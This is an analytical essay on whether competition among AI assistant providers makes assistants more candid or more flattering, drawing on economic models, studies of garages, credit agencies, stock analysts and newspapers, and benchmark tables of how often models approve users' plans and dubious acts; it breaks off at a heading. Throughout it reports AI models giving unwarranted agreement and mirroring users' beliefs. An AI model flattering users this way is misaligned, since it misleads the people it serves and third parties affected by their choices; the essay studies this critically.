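Suppose 70 of 100 users want an agreeable assistant, 30 want a candid one, and providers offering the same kind split its users equally. With two or three providers, all of them stay agreeable because any one that turned candid would lose users, so 30 people get an assistant they don't want. With four, each starts with 25 users, and one can gain by turning candid and serving those 30. The other three stay agreeable because they keep about 23 users each, while a second candid provider would get only 15.

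Now suppose that a user who wants criticism brings in $3 a month and any other user $1, perhaps because the first kind more often uses the assistant for work. The 30 users who want criticism then bring in $90 in total, and the other 70 bring in $70. Two providers would both be candid and earn $80 each, since either would drop to $70 by turning agreeable. The majority would now be the group without the kind of assistant it prefers. Three candid providers would earn only $53 each, so one would turn agreeable and earn all $70 from the majority, while the other two would earn $45 each.

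In general, *n* equally good providers all offer the same kind of assistant if the less valuable group of users brings in less than 1/*n* of the revenue. Above that share, the market splits, and each group gets its own kind of assistant. Two equally good providers therefore split the market only if the groups bring in equal revenue, and each additional provider lowers the share needed for a split. With three providers, users who want criticism can sustain a candid assistant if they each bring in about 17% more revenue than other users. With two, they must each bring in 2.3 times as much, and then both providers offer candid assistants.

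Small changes to the rules can change the prediction. If people who want criticism would rather use no assistant than a flattering one, three providers are enough for a split. With all three agreeable, each would have 23 users, while one that switched to candour would have 30. A small provider also has more reason to be different than a large one. Claude gets about 12% of web visits to large assistants, so a 30% share would be a big improvement, but ChatGPT would lose heavily by settling for that. This assumes, rather optimistically, that people would choose a candid assistant over a better or more familiar one.

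The real division may be more even than 70 to 30. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how strongly answers validated the user in three public collections of people's choices. In votes from Chatbot Arena (now LM Arena), people preferred the more validating answer in 28.4% of comparisons and the less validating one in 19.8%. In the rest, the two answers were equally validating. Without those ties, the division is 59 to 41, and a group of 41% could sustain a candid provider in a market of three. In Community Alignment, a collection from five countries, the division was almost even.

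But these votes are about individual answers, and the same person may vote for agreement in one case and criticism in another. Suppose that, instead of separate groups, everyone wants agreement on 70% of occasions and criticism on 30%. If people use only one assistant, they all choose an agreeable one, and a candid provider gets no users, however many rivals there are. If they move freely between assistants, they use whichever suits the occasion, and four providers are again enough for one to become candid. Whether people use several assistants can therefore decide whether a candid one survives.

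Providers may also compete for wins in head-to-head votes rather than for users. Against agreeable assistants, another agreeable assistant wins half the time and a candid one wins 30% of the time. Adding more providers doesn't change these rates, so none of them ever turns candid. OpenAI's "code red" of December 2025 aimed partly at winning such votes.

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, analyse developers who invest in several abilities to win such votes. Developers with the same costs can end up with the same strengths, while those with lower costs for different abilities can stay different. LM Arena's ratings show some convergence and some lasting differences. The gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026, yet in 29 of 104 pairings of a developer with a category, such as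 coding or creative writing, the developer was either relatively strong in every quarter or relatively weak in every quarter. Candour is probably easier to copy than skill at coding, since a provider can train against sycophancy, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. If any provider can do that at a similar cost, none has a lasting cost-based reason to specialise in candour.

### Newspapers that confirm what readers believe

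Gentzkow and Shapiro assume that readers want the truth. In *The Market for News*, Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005) consider readers who also like to see their beliefs confirmed. A reader likes a report less the further it is from her belief, and less the further it is from the facts, a distance they call slant. Her preferred report is (φ*b* + χ*d*) / (φ + χ), where *b* is her belief, *d* is what the data show, and φ and χ are the weights she puts on confirmation and accuracy. Suppose the houseplant entrepreneur weighs the two equally and believes that each box earns $3, while the figures show a loss of $3. She would most like to read that she breaks even.

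When all readers share a belief, a monopolist prints the report they like best and charges them the full amount it is worth to them. However many rivals enter, every newspaper prints that report with the same slant, and they undercut each other until the price falls to cost. Readers who want only information get accurate news from a monopolist and from competitors alike. In both cases competition changes only the price, because accuracy depends on what readers want.

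Users of AI assistants disagree about politics, but most of them presumably think well of their own plans and conduct. In that respect they resemble readers who share a belief, so the model implies that competition will lower prices without making flattery less common.

The result is different when readers disagree with each other. Suppose their beliefs are spread evenly from −1 to 1. A monopolist that serves them all slants toward the middle. Two rival newspapers slant toward −1.5 and 1.5, further out than the most extreme readers, to avoid a price war. If readers weigh confirmation and accuracy equally, with both weights set at 1, each newspaper can charge a price of 3 at those positions. If one moved in from −1.5 to −1, its share of readers would rise from 50% to 54%, but the two products would be closer substitutes, so its price would fall to 2.71 and it would earn less.

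That reasoning applies only when newspapers charge a price. A free newspaper has no price to protect, so it can gain readers by moving toward the middle without losing anything. Most ChatGPT users don't pay, so rival assistants seem unlikely to become more flattering or more critical than anyone wants. That outcome is more plausible for paid subscriptions. Mullainathan and Shleifer add that one owner of two newspapers would cater to both kinds of reader but would not make either paper more extreme than its most extreme readers, because the owner has no rival to differentiate from. Likewise, a single AI provider without competitors could offer both a gentle and a blunt assistant.

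### Asking two assistants

Newspapers with opposing slants can still inform someone who reads them all. Mullainathan and Shleifer assume that newspapers slant by leaving things out. When unemployment rises from 6.1% to 6.3%, one newspaper can run the headline "Recession Fears Grow" and another "Turnaround in Sight" without either printing anything false. Suppose ten facts bear on the houseplant plan, five favourable and five unfavourable. An optimistic newspaper omits three of the unfavourable facts, and a pessimistic one omits three of the favourable ones. Someone who reads both gets all ten. Rivalry between slanted newspapers therefore leaves this conscientious reader better informed, although it leaves the ordinary reader worse informed.

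A reader of both newspapers gains much less if they slant the same way. In the model, such newspapers drop the same facts in the same order, so reading both tells her only what the less slanted one printed. Two assistants that both favour the person asking would create the same problem, though it would be less severe if they omitted different facts. If each left out three of the five unfavourable facts at random, the entrepreneur would see an average of 3.2 by asking both, compared with two by asking only one.

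Assistants can realistically flatter by omission. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) distinguishes sycophancy from hallucination by describing it as a bias in what data people see. In its experiment, people tried to work out the rule behind sets of numbers with a chatbot's help. An ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as one set up to confirm the user's guess. Its examples all fitted both the true rule and the user's narrower guess, so they gave the user no reason to doubt that guess, whereas randomly chosen examples did.

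Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that obvious flattery makes people suspicious enough to reconsider on their own, so the missing facts have to come from a second source.

It is much less clear that people compare AI assistants the way the conscientious reader compares newspapers. Someone who writes code with one assistant and edits photographs with another isn't comparing the two. Raman and colleagues examined traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many developers. They calculated the effective number of developers in use, which is 2 if two developers have equal shares and about 1.2 if the shares are 90% and 10%. This number rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. The rise shows that demand spread across developers, which could happen even if no one put the same question to two of them. Some of the traffic comes from software that picks a model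 automatically.

Users tend to return to assistants they already use, which limits how much they compare them with others. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten users who sent factual questions to competing models and mostly went back to those that had answered correctly. The most accurate model, Qwen3, received 57.8% of the questions in the second half of the simulation if it had been available from the start, but 36.0% if it arrived halfway through, against the same six rivals. These users even learned after each question whether the answer was right, which real users often don't. A provider that became candid would therefore probably not win all 30 of its natural users at once, and in a market of four it needs more than 25 of them to gain from the change.

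### A better model that leaves users worse off

Many companies don't build the model they offer. The design company Canva, for example, has put other firms' image generators into its product. Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Market Games for Generative Models*, study how such companies choose which model to offer. In their game, each group of users scores every model and goes to the company whose model it scores highest, splitting equally in a tie. A company's payoff is its share of users multiplied by the score they give its model.

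One of their examples has two companies and two groups of equal size. To apply it to assistants, suppose that one group wants agreement and the other wants criticism, and give the models suitable names:

| Model | Score from those who want agreement | Score from those who want criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Flatterer | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Balanced | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| All-rounder (arrives later) | 0.91 | 0.77 |

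At first only the flatterer and the balanced model exist, and each company offers a different one. The company with the flatterer serves half the users and earns 0.45. If it switched to the balanced model, the two companies would share all the users and it would earn 0.41. The company with the balanced model earns 0.40 and would earn 0.31 if it switched to the flatterer.

When the all-rounder becomes available, the first company adopts it because its users like it slightly better than the flatterer. The second company now earns more by copying the first (0.42) than by keeping the balanced model (0.40), so both offer the all-rounder. Users who want agreement gain 0.01, those who want criticism lose 0.03, and average satisfaction falls from 0.85 to 0.84. The loss is tiny, but it shows that when companies have more models to choose from, users can end up with fewer distinct products and lower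 average satisfaction.

In theory, companies offer different models if each earns more from the group it serves best than it would by copying a rival and sharing that rival's users. They offer the same model if each would earn more from an equal share of all users than from having one group to itself. A model with a poor average score can therefore stay on the market if a large enough group clearly prefers it.

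Wei and colleagues also give a formula for how large a majority must be for every company to offer that majority's favourite model. The threshold is 1 − 1/(1 + 2Γ/ρ), where ρ is the favourite's lead among the majority and Γ is the largest difference between the favourite and any other model among everyone else. If ρ and Γ are equal, the threshold is two thirds. The formula omits the number of companies, which matters under the paper's own definition of payoffs. Suppose 70% of users prefer an agreeable model and 30% a candid one, and each model scores 0.9 with the group that prefers it and 0.8 with the other. The majority exceeds the threshold, so by the formula every company should offer the agreeable model. This holds with two or three companies. With four, each would earn 0.22 by offering the agreeable model, but one could earn 0.27 by switching to the candid one.

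Adding companies does not always help users either. In the 70/30 market, people who want criticism gain nothing until a fourth provider enters. Wei and colleagues show that an extra company can even reduce satisfaction, for instance by setting off a cycle in which companies keep changing models in response to each other. But in their experiment with five image generators and six simulated groups of users, satisfaction rose as the number of companies grew from one to six, though it never reached the best possible level. All of these scores measure how well a product matches users' preferences, so more skilful flattery would count as an improvement.

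### What personalisation guarantees

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*. Their proof about the drug companies concerned a single doctor, but here there are many users, and a provider can treat each one differently, as an assistant with a memory can. The result assumes that, for at least some of the providers, each provider's gain is a sum of separate parts, one for each user's decision. It also assumes that each user's interest is a weighted sum of the parts of these providers' gains that concern her, with no negative weights. If both assumptions hold, every equilibrium gives her results as good as she would get from a provider that wanted only what she wants and knew what all these providers know. If they hold only roughly, she may do somewhat worse.

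Without personalisation, the same conditions can leave everyone uninformed. Suppose Ann and Ben both need to know the same fact. One provider gains 1 unit if Ann acts on it and 2 units if Ben, not knowing it, plays safe. Its rival gains 1 unit if Ben acts on it and 2 if Ann plays safe. If each provider must give everyone the same answer, revealing the fact to one user reveals it to both, so the provider would gain 1 unit but lose 2. Both providers therefore reveal nothing and earn 2 units each. With personalisation, competition works for each user separately. The first provider tells Ann and the second tells Ben, so both users learn the fact and each provider earns only 1 unit.

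Personalisation also prevents a new user whose interests break the conditions from weakening the guarantee for existing users.

All of this depends on what counts as the user's interest. In the model, that interest depends on her decision and the facts, such as whether a doctor prescribes the better drug, and not on whether she enjoys the answer. Treating "I was right" as a decision that she values whatever the facts are could bring a wish for validation into the model, but she can make that decision without advice, so the guarantee would give her nothing extra.

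The alternative is to change the model so that users gain from pleasing answers and providers gain from giving them. The same reasoning would then guarantee each user the answer she values most. If the houseplant entrepreneur valued encouragement at 6 units and a correct warning at 5, competition would reliably get her encouragement, and by the paper's definition the market would have served her perfectly.

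Collina and colleagues used opinion surveys for their own test, with demographic groups as the users and language models as the providers. They scored each answer by the share of a group's members who gave it themselves, so the best answer for conservatives was the one most conservatives had chosen. Weighted combinations of several models matched the groups' opinions better than the best single model did. This scoring is a reasonable measure of good service for questions about values, but for questions of fact it would reward telling each group what it already believes.

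### One assistant that adapts to everyone

In the 70/30 market each provider had to choose one kind of assistant, but an assistant that recognises what each user wants can serve both groups. Suppose four providers, with 25 users each, all offer such an assistant, and it recognises everyone who wants agreement but only a share *q* of the 30 users who want criticism. A provider that switched to a purely candid assistant would win all the users whom its rivals misread and a quarter of the others who want criticism, or 30(1 − *q*) + 30*q*/4. That is more than 25 only if *q* is below about 22%, so with four providers even rather poor adaptation is enough to make switching unattractive. With ten providers, each starts with only ten users, and switching would gain users if *q* were below about 74%.

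Adaptation also takes away the conscientious reader's advantage of being able to compare sources with different slants. Rival newspapers slant in opposite directions because their readers disagree, and separate flattering and critical assistants would also give a user something to compare. But for an adaptive assistant, each user is a separate market with a single belief, and in such a market competition lowers the price without changing the slant. A user who asks a second adaptive assistant will get another answer slanted toward her belief.

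Much depends on whether the assistant learns that a user wants criticism or simply learns what she believes and repeats it. The evidence so far points more toward repetition. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 14 models messages from invented users that invited unwarranted agreement. When a one-paragraph description of the user came just before the message, unwarranted agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average, and it rose in every model, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of somebody else made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the person and the message. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links stored user profiles to more agreement and suggests that models often personalise by mirroring the user, though information about the user did not make GPT-5.1 more sycophantic.

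The models in the Meta study also agreed more with users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. Even without a description, they gave unwarranted agreement to 34.2% of messages from these users, compared with 14.0% of messages from users who seemed open to disagreement. The messages were written to provoke agreement, so real rates may be very different. But if ordinary conversations follow the same pattern, the market could split even if no provider sold two products, and users who got agreement would see no sign that others were getting criticism.

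## What did competition do in other markets for judgments?

Economic models give different answers about whether competition makes advisers honest, largely because they are built on different assumptions about what customers want and can check. Researchers have measured what happened in some older markets, where garages certify cars, rating agencies grade bonds, stock analysts forecast profits and newspapers report on politics. In each of these markets, as with AI assistants, someone would like a particular verdict whether or not the facts support it.

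### Garages that pass dirty cars

New York State requires emissions tests for cars and leaves the testing to private garages. The state fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so a garage can't win customers by charging less, but it can win them by passing their cars. The test brings in little money, while a year's service and repairs on a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost about $2,200, roughly half of it gross profit. If only one in twenty such owners leaves because their car failed, the garage loses an average of $55 in yearly gross profit for each car it fails, which is more than it charged for the test.

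In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) examined 28 million tests that 11,423 garages carried out from 2007 to 2010. They counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, and adjusted for the neighbourhood, the year, and each car's model, age and mileage. The pass rate was 0.09 percentage points higher with each additional rival. Since 93% of cars pass anyway, this means that a garage with one more rival passed about one in 80 of the cars it would otherwise have failed. The average garage had 1.6 rivals. Bennett and colleagues estimate that without any rivals, garages would have failed at least 39,000 more cars over the four years.

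Pass rates might also be higher where garages are plentiful because people there look after their cars better. To test for cheating, Bennett and colleagues compared cars that were easier to pass dishonestly with cars that were harder. A mechanic can erase the fault codes in a car's computer, but this also resets the computer's self-checks, which take some driving to complete. Cars from 2000 or earlier were easier to pass this way because they were allowed two incomplete checks, while newer cars were allowed only one. Each additional rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 percentage points and barely changed that of the newer ones. Cheating explains this pattern better than good maintenance does, although older cars also fail more often, so their pass rate has more room to rise for any reason.

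Garages were also more lenient toward customers who might leave. Additional rivals did not raise the pass rate of luxury cars, whose owners switch garages less than other drivers. Newly opened garages, which had few regular customers, responded about four times as strongly to each rival as established ones. This happened even though cheating was illegal and the state was looking for it. In 2010, New York carried out nearly 7,000 audits, revoked 66 garages' inspection licences and suspended 109 others.

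Another of the checks is less reassuring than the paper suggests. Some garages test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, so they have no customers to lose and competition should not affect their results. Bennett and colleagues report that rivals did not make these garages more lenient. But their estimates imply that the garages' pass rate was about 0.8 percentage points lower for each neighbouring garage. Something other than competition evidently affects test results in areas with many garages, and Bennett and colleagues accept that they can't definitively show that competition caused the leniency.

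### When the company being judged pays

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, on a scale from AAA down to D. Investors can read most ratings for free. The company that issues a bond pays for the rating and wants a high one because that lowers the interest it must offer. Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), dominated this business for decades. Then another agency, Fitch, increased its share of ratings in the typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

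Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, Fitch's average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in a group that includes airlines, trucking and pipelines. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses such differences between industries to test whether Moody's and S&P gave better ratings where they faced more competition.

Becker and Milbourn found the opposite. When Fitch's share of an industry was 14 points higher, S&P rated companies an average of 0.19 steps higher, as if one company in five had moved up a step, such as from A− to A. When they followed the same companies over time, the effect fell to about one company in nine and was only marginally significant. The effect was larger for companies with heavy debts, which have the most to gain from a good rating.

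The ratings became less informative as well as higher. Where competition was high, the link between a bond's rating and the return investors demanded for holding it was a third weaker than where competition was low. The ratings were also worse at predicting which companies would default on their debts. In one analysis, companies with poor ratings were 7.7 times as likely as those with good ratings to default within three years when competition was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high. Investors could have adjusted for ratings that were all one step too high, but no adjustment could restore the lost information about which companies were riskier. Similarly, a user can allow for an AI assistant that is always a little too kind, but not for one that praises good and bad business plans alike.

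Becker and Milbourn's preferred explanation resembles Iyidogan and Ozkes's model of AI providers that check their answers only if they expect to profit from keeping customers. Many bonds run for ten or twenty years, so nobody can quickly tell whether a rating was right. An agency's main reason to be careful is the future income that a good reputation will bring. A new rival takes some of that income, so the agency has less reason to protect its reputation. In this account, the value of a reputation depends on the revenues it brings, whereas a stock analyst reported in 2007 that S&P claimed "reputation is more important than revenues".

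The main objection is that Fitch chose where to grow. If it had expanded in booming industries, for instance, ratings there might have risen anyway. Becker and Milbourn found no sign that Fitch's share followed borrowing or profits. The bonds Fitch rated also tended to have lower ratings from the other two agencies, which should have worked against Becker and Milbourn's result. But in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) corrected for hidden differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings. They concluded that competition had not inflated ratings, so whether it did harm remains in dispute.

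The effect may also depend on who the new competitor is. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that between 2000 and 2016, S&P and Moody's rated governments' debt higher after Fitch gained market share, but lower after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. Becker and Milbourn also cite a study by Doherty and colleagues in which the arrival of a second agency improved the quality of insurance companies' ratings. Replacing a monopoly with two competitors may therefore do more good than adding a third.

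### When the people using a forecast want it to be right

Stock analysts work for brokerage houses and publish forecasts of companies' profits. The large investors who use the forecasts pay for them indirectly and want them to be accurate. But the companies want optimistic forecasts, and an analyst's employer may hope to sell those companies banking services. On average, the forecasts were too high by about 2.7% of the share price.

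*Competition and Bias* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2010) has better evidence about cause and effect than the studies of garages and ratings, because the changes in competition it studies came from mergers between brokerage houses. When two houses merge and both have an analyst covering the same oil company, the merged house usually keeps only one. The oil company then has one analyst fewer, for reasons that have nothing to do with its prospects. Hong and Kacperczyk found 15 such mergers between 1980 and 2005, affecting 948 stocks, and compared each affected stock with others of similar size, valuation, past returns and number of analysts.

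In the year after a merger, the affected stocks lost about one analyst relative to other stocks, and the average forecast became more optimistic by 0.13% of the share price, about a twentieth of the usual bias. The merged houses might have kept their more optimistic analysts, so Hong and Kacperczyk repeated the comparison using only analysts who worked elsewhere. These analysts, who had only lost a competitor, became more optimistic by almost as much, 0.11%.

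The effect was greatest for stocks that had few analysts to begin with:

| Analysts covering the stock before the merger | Rise in optimism, as a share of the stock price |
|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 0.78% |
| 6 to 20 | 0.17% |
| More than 20 | 0.03% (not significant) |

Hong and Kacperczyk think that having more analysts raises the chance that at least one will be independent, and that one honest report can force the others to follow. Their example is Meredith Whitney, a little-known analyst who warned in October 2007 that Citibank might go bankrupt. Other analysts then reported the same bad news. But more than 20 analysts were covering the bank at the time, so having many analysts does not ensure that they report bad news promptly. Evidence from analysts' careers also supports the view that competition encourages independence. Optimistic analysts were more likely to move to a larger brokerage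 house, but this advantage shrank when many others covered the same stocks.

The increase for all stocks together is only marginally significant, though the evidence is somewhat stronger when the merging houses' analysts are excluded. Competition may also affect forecasts in other ways. *Does Competition Induce Hardworking or Herding?* suggests that analysts with fewer rivals may put less effort into gathering information, which would make their forecasts worse, or feel less need to follow the crowd, which could make them better.

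Jame, Markov and Wolfe studied the opposite change, the arrival of a new competitor. Estimize is an open website that collects short-term profit forecasts from the public. After it began covering a company, professional analysts' short-term forecasts for that company became less biased. The improvement was greater where the analysts had fewer professional rivals, and where Estimize's own forecasts were more accurate and less biased. But the analysts' longer-term forecasts and their advice on which stocks to buy, which people could not compare with Estimize's forecasts, did not change.

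The improvement was greater where Estimize was less biased, which also suggests that a new AI assistant would do little to increase candour if it flattered users as much as existing ones do.

### Newspapers that sound like their readers

A newspaper's customers may prefer news that fits their politics. To test whether papers provide it, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, measured slant using the language of politicians. In Congress in 2005, Republicans called the tax on inherited wealth the "death tax" 365 times and the "estate tax" 46 times. Democrats used "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. A newspaper got a more Republican score if its news articles favoured "death tax" and other phrases typical of Republicans. Gentzkow and Shapiro scored 433 daily papers, which had about three quarters of American newspaper circulation.

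Newspapers with Republican language sold relatively more copies in Republican postcodes, even within the same local market. Gentzkow and Shapiro used such differences to estimate the slant that would earn each newspaper the most money, and on average the newspapers were close to it. The politics of a newspaper's local readers explained about 20% of the variation in slant, while the owner's identity explained about 4%, which was not statistically significant.

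To test whether newspapers followed their readers' politics or shaped them, Gentzkow and Shapiro used church attendance, which predicts how people vote but which a newspaper is unlikely to change. Papers in more religious areas leaned further toward the Republicans, which suggests that they followed their readers.

Gentzkow and Shapiro did not test the effect of competition. They treated each newspaper as a local monopoly when they calculated its most profitable slant, and found that this slant still fitted the paper's readers. This supports the view that an AI provider would have reason to agree with its users even without rivals, as OpenAI's growth targets also suggest. The slant measure also doesn't show which papers were accurate, since a paper can call the same tax the "death tax" or the "estate tax" and still get every fact right.

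Hong and Kacperczyk describe research by Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin on nineteenth-century American newspapers, many of which spoke for the politicians who funded them. Late in the century, cheap newsprint brought more competition, which made objective reporting more profitable. Competing for readers could free a newspaper from its political sponsors because readers and sponsors wanted different things. Competition offers much less protection against slant that readers enjoy.

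### Who pays, what they want and when they find out

These markets differ in who pays for the judgment, what customers want from it and how soon mistakes become apparent. The table also includes four common uses of AI assistants, for which the last column is a prediction based on the older markets.

| Judgment | Who pays | What customers want | How soon errors show | Effect of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
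| Emissions test | Car owner | A pass | Rarely, and the pollution harms others | More leniency |
| Credit rating | Company being rated | A high rating | Often after years | Higher, less informative ratings (disputed) |
| Profit forecast | Investors, indirectly | Accuracy, though the companies want optimism | Usually within a year or so | Less optimism |
| Political news | Readers | News that fits their views | Seldom | Not tested in the 2010 study |
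| Code that must run | User or employer | Working code | Often within minutes | More accuracy |
| Medical question | Mostly the user | The right answer, and often reassurance | Days to years, or never | Mixed |
| Feedback on one's writing | Mostly the user | Improvement, praise or both | Weeks or months, often without a reason | More praise, except where editors or employers judge the result |
| Advice about a quarrel | Mostly the user | Often to hear that she was right | Often never | More agreement, if anything |

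Four markets are too few to show which of these differences matters most, especially as several occur together. Rating agencies and stock analysts, for example, differ both in who pays and in how quickly the facts become known. But who pays can't explain everything. Car owners pay for their own tests, and garages served them by passing dirty cars, so the fact that users pay for AI assistants doesn't ensure that the assistants will be candid with them.

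The results are consistent with competition giving customers more of what they want. Car owners wanted a pass and rated companies wanted a high grade, and in the original studies both got more of what they wanted where competition was stronger. Investors wanted accurate forecasts, and more competition gave them less biased ones.

The evidence is less consistent on whether competition helps more when errors show sooner. Becker and Milbourn suggest that slow feedback helps explain why competition hurt ratings but improved forecasts. If so, competition should help most with forecasts that investors can check quickly. Consistent with this, Estimize improved only short-term forecasts. But after the mergers, forecasts of long-term growth rose by about 9% of their usual spread, compared with about 4% for annual forecasts. Hong and Kacperczyk suggest that competition may matter more when a forecast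 is hard to verify, because then only other analysts can keep the forecaster honest.

Programming is the AI use most like a short-term profit forecast, since programmers want code that works and can quickly test whether it does. But some errors take much longer to notice. A security flaw can remain in a program for years without stopping it from running.

Medical questions are harder to classify. A patient who asks about a lump wants the right answer but also hopes to hear that it is harmless. A doctor's examination may settle the question within days. But if the patient believes a false reassurance and stays at home, she may not discover the mistake until treatment has become much more difficult. And if the lump was harmless, a careful assistant that sent her to a doctor may seem to have worried her for nothing.

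Whether writers learn if an assistant's praise was deserved depends largely on whether someone else will judge their work. An employee whose manager returns her report the next day soon finds out. A novelist might wait months for a publisher's rejection, which usually comes without an explanation. Some people write only for themselves, and praise may be what they wanted from the assistant. Nothing later will contradict it.

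Advice about a quarrel is most like the emissions test. The user often wants to be told they were right, as a driver wants a pass. If the assistant wrongly says so, some of the harm falls on someone else, such as a sister-in-law who never gets an apology. That person has no say in which assistant the user chooses, just as people who breathe the exhaust have no say in which garage a driver visits.

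But unlike a driver with a dirty car, most people who ask an assistant about a quarrel have some reason to want the truth. They want to know what to think or do, and they can lose a friend by relying on a false answer. The driver wants a certificate to show to the state, and she gains from it even if she knows it is false. This difference disappears if the user plans to show the answer to her sister-in-law as proof that she was right.

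### One model for every use

Unlike the sellers in these older markets, an AI provider may use one model to check code, discuss symptoms, praise poems and take sides in quarrels, often for one monthly fee. Competition could therefore push the same model toward accuracy in some conversations and agreement in others.

The garages show how selling several services together can encourage leniency. They earned little from the test fee but could lose a lot if an angry owner took her repairs elsewhere. Likewise, if an assistant tells a programmer she was wrong about her sister-in-law, the provider risks losing her whole subscription, including what she pays for help with code.

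However, a user who depends on an assistant for her work may also be less likely to leave it over one unwelcome answer. Similarly, when there were rival garages nearby, owners of luxury cars were less likely than other drivers to switch. In an invented example, a casual user is worth $50 a year to the provider and has a 2% chance of leaving after a candid answer about a quarrel, so candour costs the provider $1 on average. If a programmer is worth $240 but has only a 0.2% chance of leaving, it costs 48 cents. Combining uses makes candour cheaper for the provider if it cuts the chance of leaving by a larger factor than it raises the customer's value.

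It is also unclear whether candour in one use carries over to another. Training a model to admit that its code has failed might make it more willing to tell a novelist that her plot doesn't work. But requests for code are easy to tell apart from requests for advice about a quarrel, so a provider could train a model to be candid about code and indulgent about quarrels. Demand from business customers for reliable code would then do little to make personal advice more candid.

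AI providers can also compete in more ways than garages could. The garages all sold the same test at the same price, so leniency was one of the few ways to stand out. An AI provider can offer a cheaper, faster or more capable assistant, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants cared more about getting a newer model than extra flattery. AI providers may therefore face less pressure to please than the garages did, though the difference is smaller for free users, because no provider can offer them a lower price.

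The number of existing competitors matters too. Losing an analyst had the largest effect on stocks covered by five or fewer analysts, and the first nearby rival affected a garage about three times as much as the average rival did. Users can already choose among several large AI assistants, so adding another may do little to make assistants more candid or more agreeable.

Bond ratings and profit forecasts are on public record, so anyone can compare them with later defaults and profits, and an analyst like Whitney can contradict her colleagues. An assistant's answer about a quarrel is usually private, so a more candid rival can seldom contradict it.

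## Do providers that advertise honesty behave differently, and does it win them users?

Because assistants answer in private, a provider that wants credit for candour has to advertise it. A provider whose assistant flatters users can make the same claim. Researchers can check such claims by asking several assistants the same questions, but few users will do this.

### What the companies have promised

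Google's claim was the most specific. When it launched Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, two executives wrote in Pichai's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* that the model tells users "what you need to hear, not just what you want to hear", which is close to a definition of candour. They also reported "reduced sycophancy", without giving a figure, and announced that Gemini 3 ranked first on LM Arena. Fortune (2025) called flattery a "much-disliked" feature of chatbots in its coverage of the launch, though experiments suggest that people mainly dislike the flattery they recognise.

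In July 2026 Elon Musk called Grok 4.5 "maximally truth-seeking" compared with its competitors, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). His company, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), was selling the model mainly for coding and office work, where users can catch false answers more easily than when they ask about a quarrel.

OpenAI presented GPT-5 as less sycophantic in August 2025 and published its own scores to support the claim. By March 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was promoting a different quality, ChatGPT's "humanity". When a user wrote that this was ChatGPT's most distinguishing characteristic, Altman replied that he generally agreed, according to TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says*.

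Anthropic has been more guarded about Claude. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, it analysed 1.5 million conversations, reported cases in which Claude had weakened users' ability to make their own decisions, and concluded that reducing sycophancy would not be enough to prevent this. Users had at first rated some of these conversations positively. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules that tell their models not to be sycophantic.

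### How far apart are the models?

Cheng and colleagues tested their 11 models between March and August 2025, before Google and Musk made these claims. The table gives seven of the models. It counts only replies that took a clear side, and shows how many of those approved of what the user had done or planned:

| Who replied | Requests for advice | Statements about harmful or dubious acts |
|---|---|---|
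| People | 39.1% | not measured |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.5% | 28.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.6% | 25.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 82.6% | 21.6% |
| GPT-5 | 90.9% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 67.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 94.2% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94.3% | 70.7% |

On requests for advice, all 11 models were within 17 points of each other, and even the least approving model was 38 points above people. For this kind of question, whether someone asks an assistant or a person matters much more than which assistant they ask.

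The models differed far more on Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The Decoder reports that Gemini took the poster's side in 18% of cases, DeepSeek in 76% and Qwen in 79%. The human rate is zero by design, so the gap between the best and worst models (61 points) was much larger than the gap between the best model and people (18 points).

Qwen's results also show that a single score is weak evidence of how strict a model is. Of the 11 models, Qwen was the most lenient on the Reddit posts but the least approving of the harmful acts, so its maker could truthfully advertise it as the strictest by citing only the harmful-acts score.

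The results for GPT-5 depend heavily on how one counts. It took a clear side on only 8% of the harmful acts. As a share of all its replies, it explicitly approved of 4.4% of these acts, compared with 14.5% for GPT-4o, which moves it from sixth highest of the 11 to second lowest. On requests for advice, the same recalculation has the opposite effect, because GPT-5 explicitly approved in 39% of all its replies and GPT-4o in only 19%. Some of that approval was surely deserved, but the advice results don't reflect the drop of almost two thirds in OpenAI's own sycophancy score between the two models.

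A study by Kirgis and colleagues may explain the difference. They held long simulated conversations with both models and rated how intense the overt praise was. In ChatGPT itself, the average fell from 1.66 for GPT-4o to 0.78 for GPT-5, according to Klem and Peters (2026) in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*. OpenAI may have removed much of the gushing praise that users had mocked while leaving the model about as likely to tell them that their plans were sensible.

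### Why do tests disagree about who is worst?

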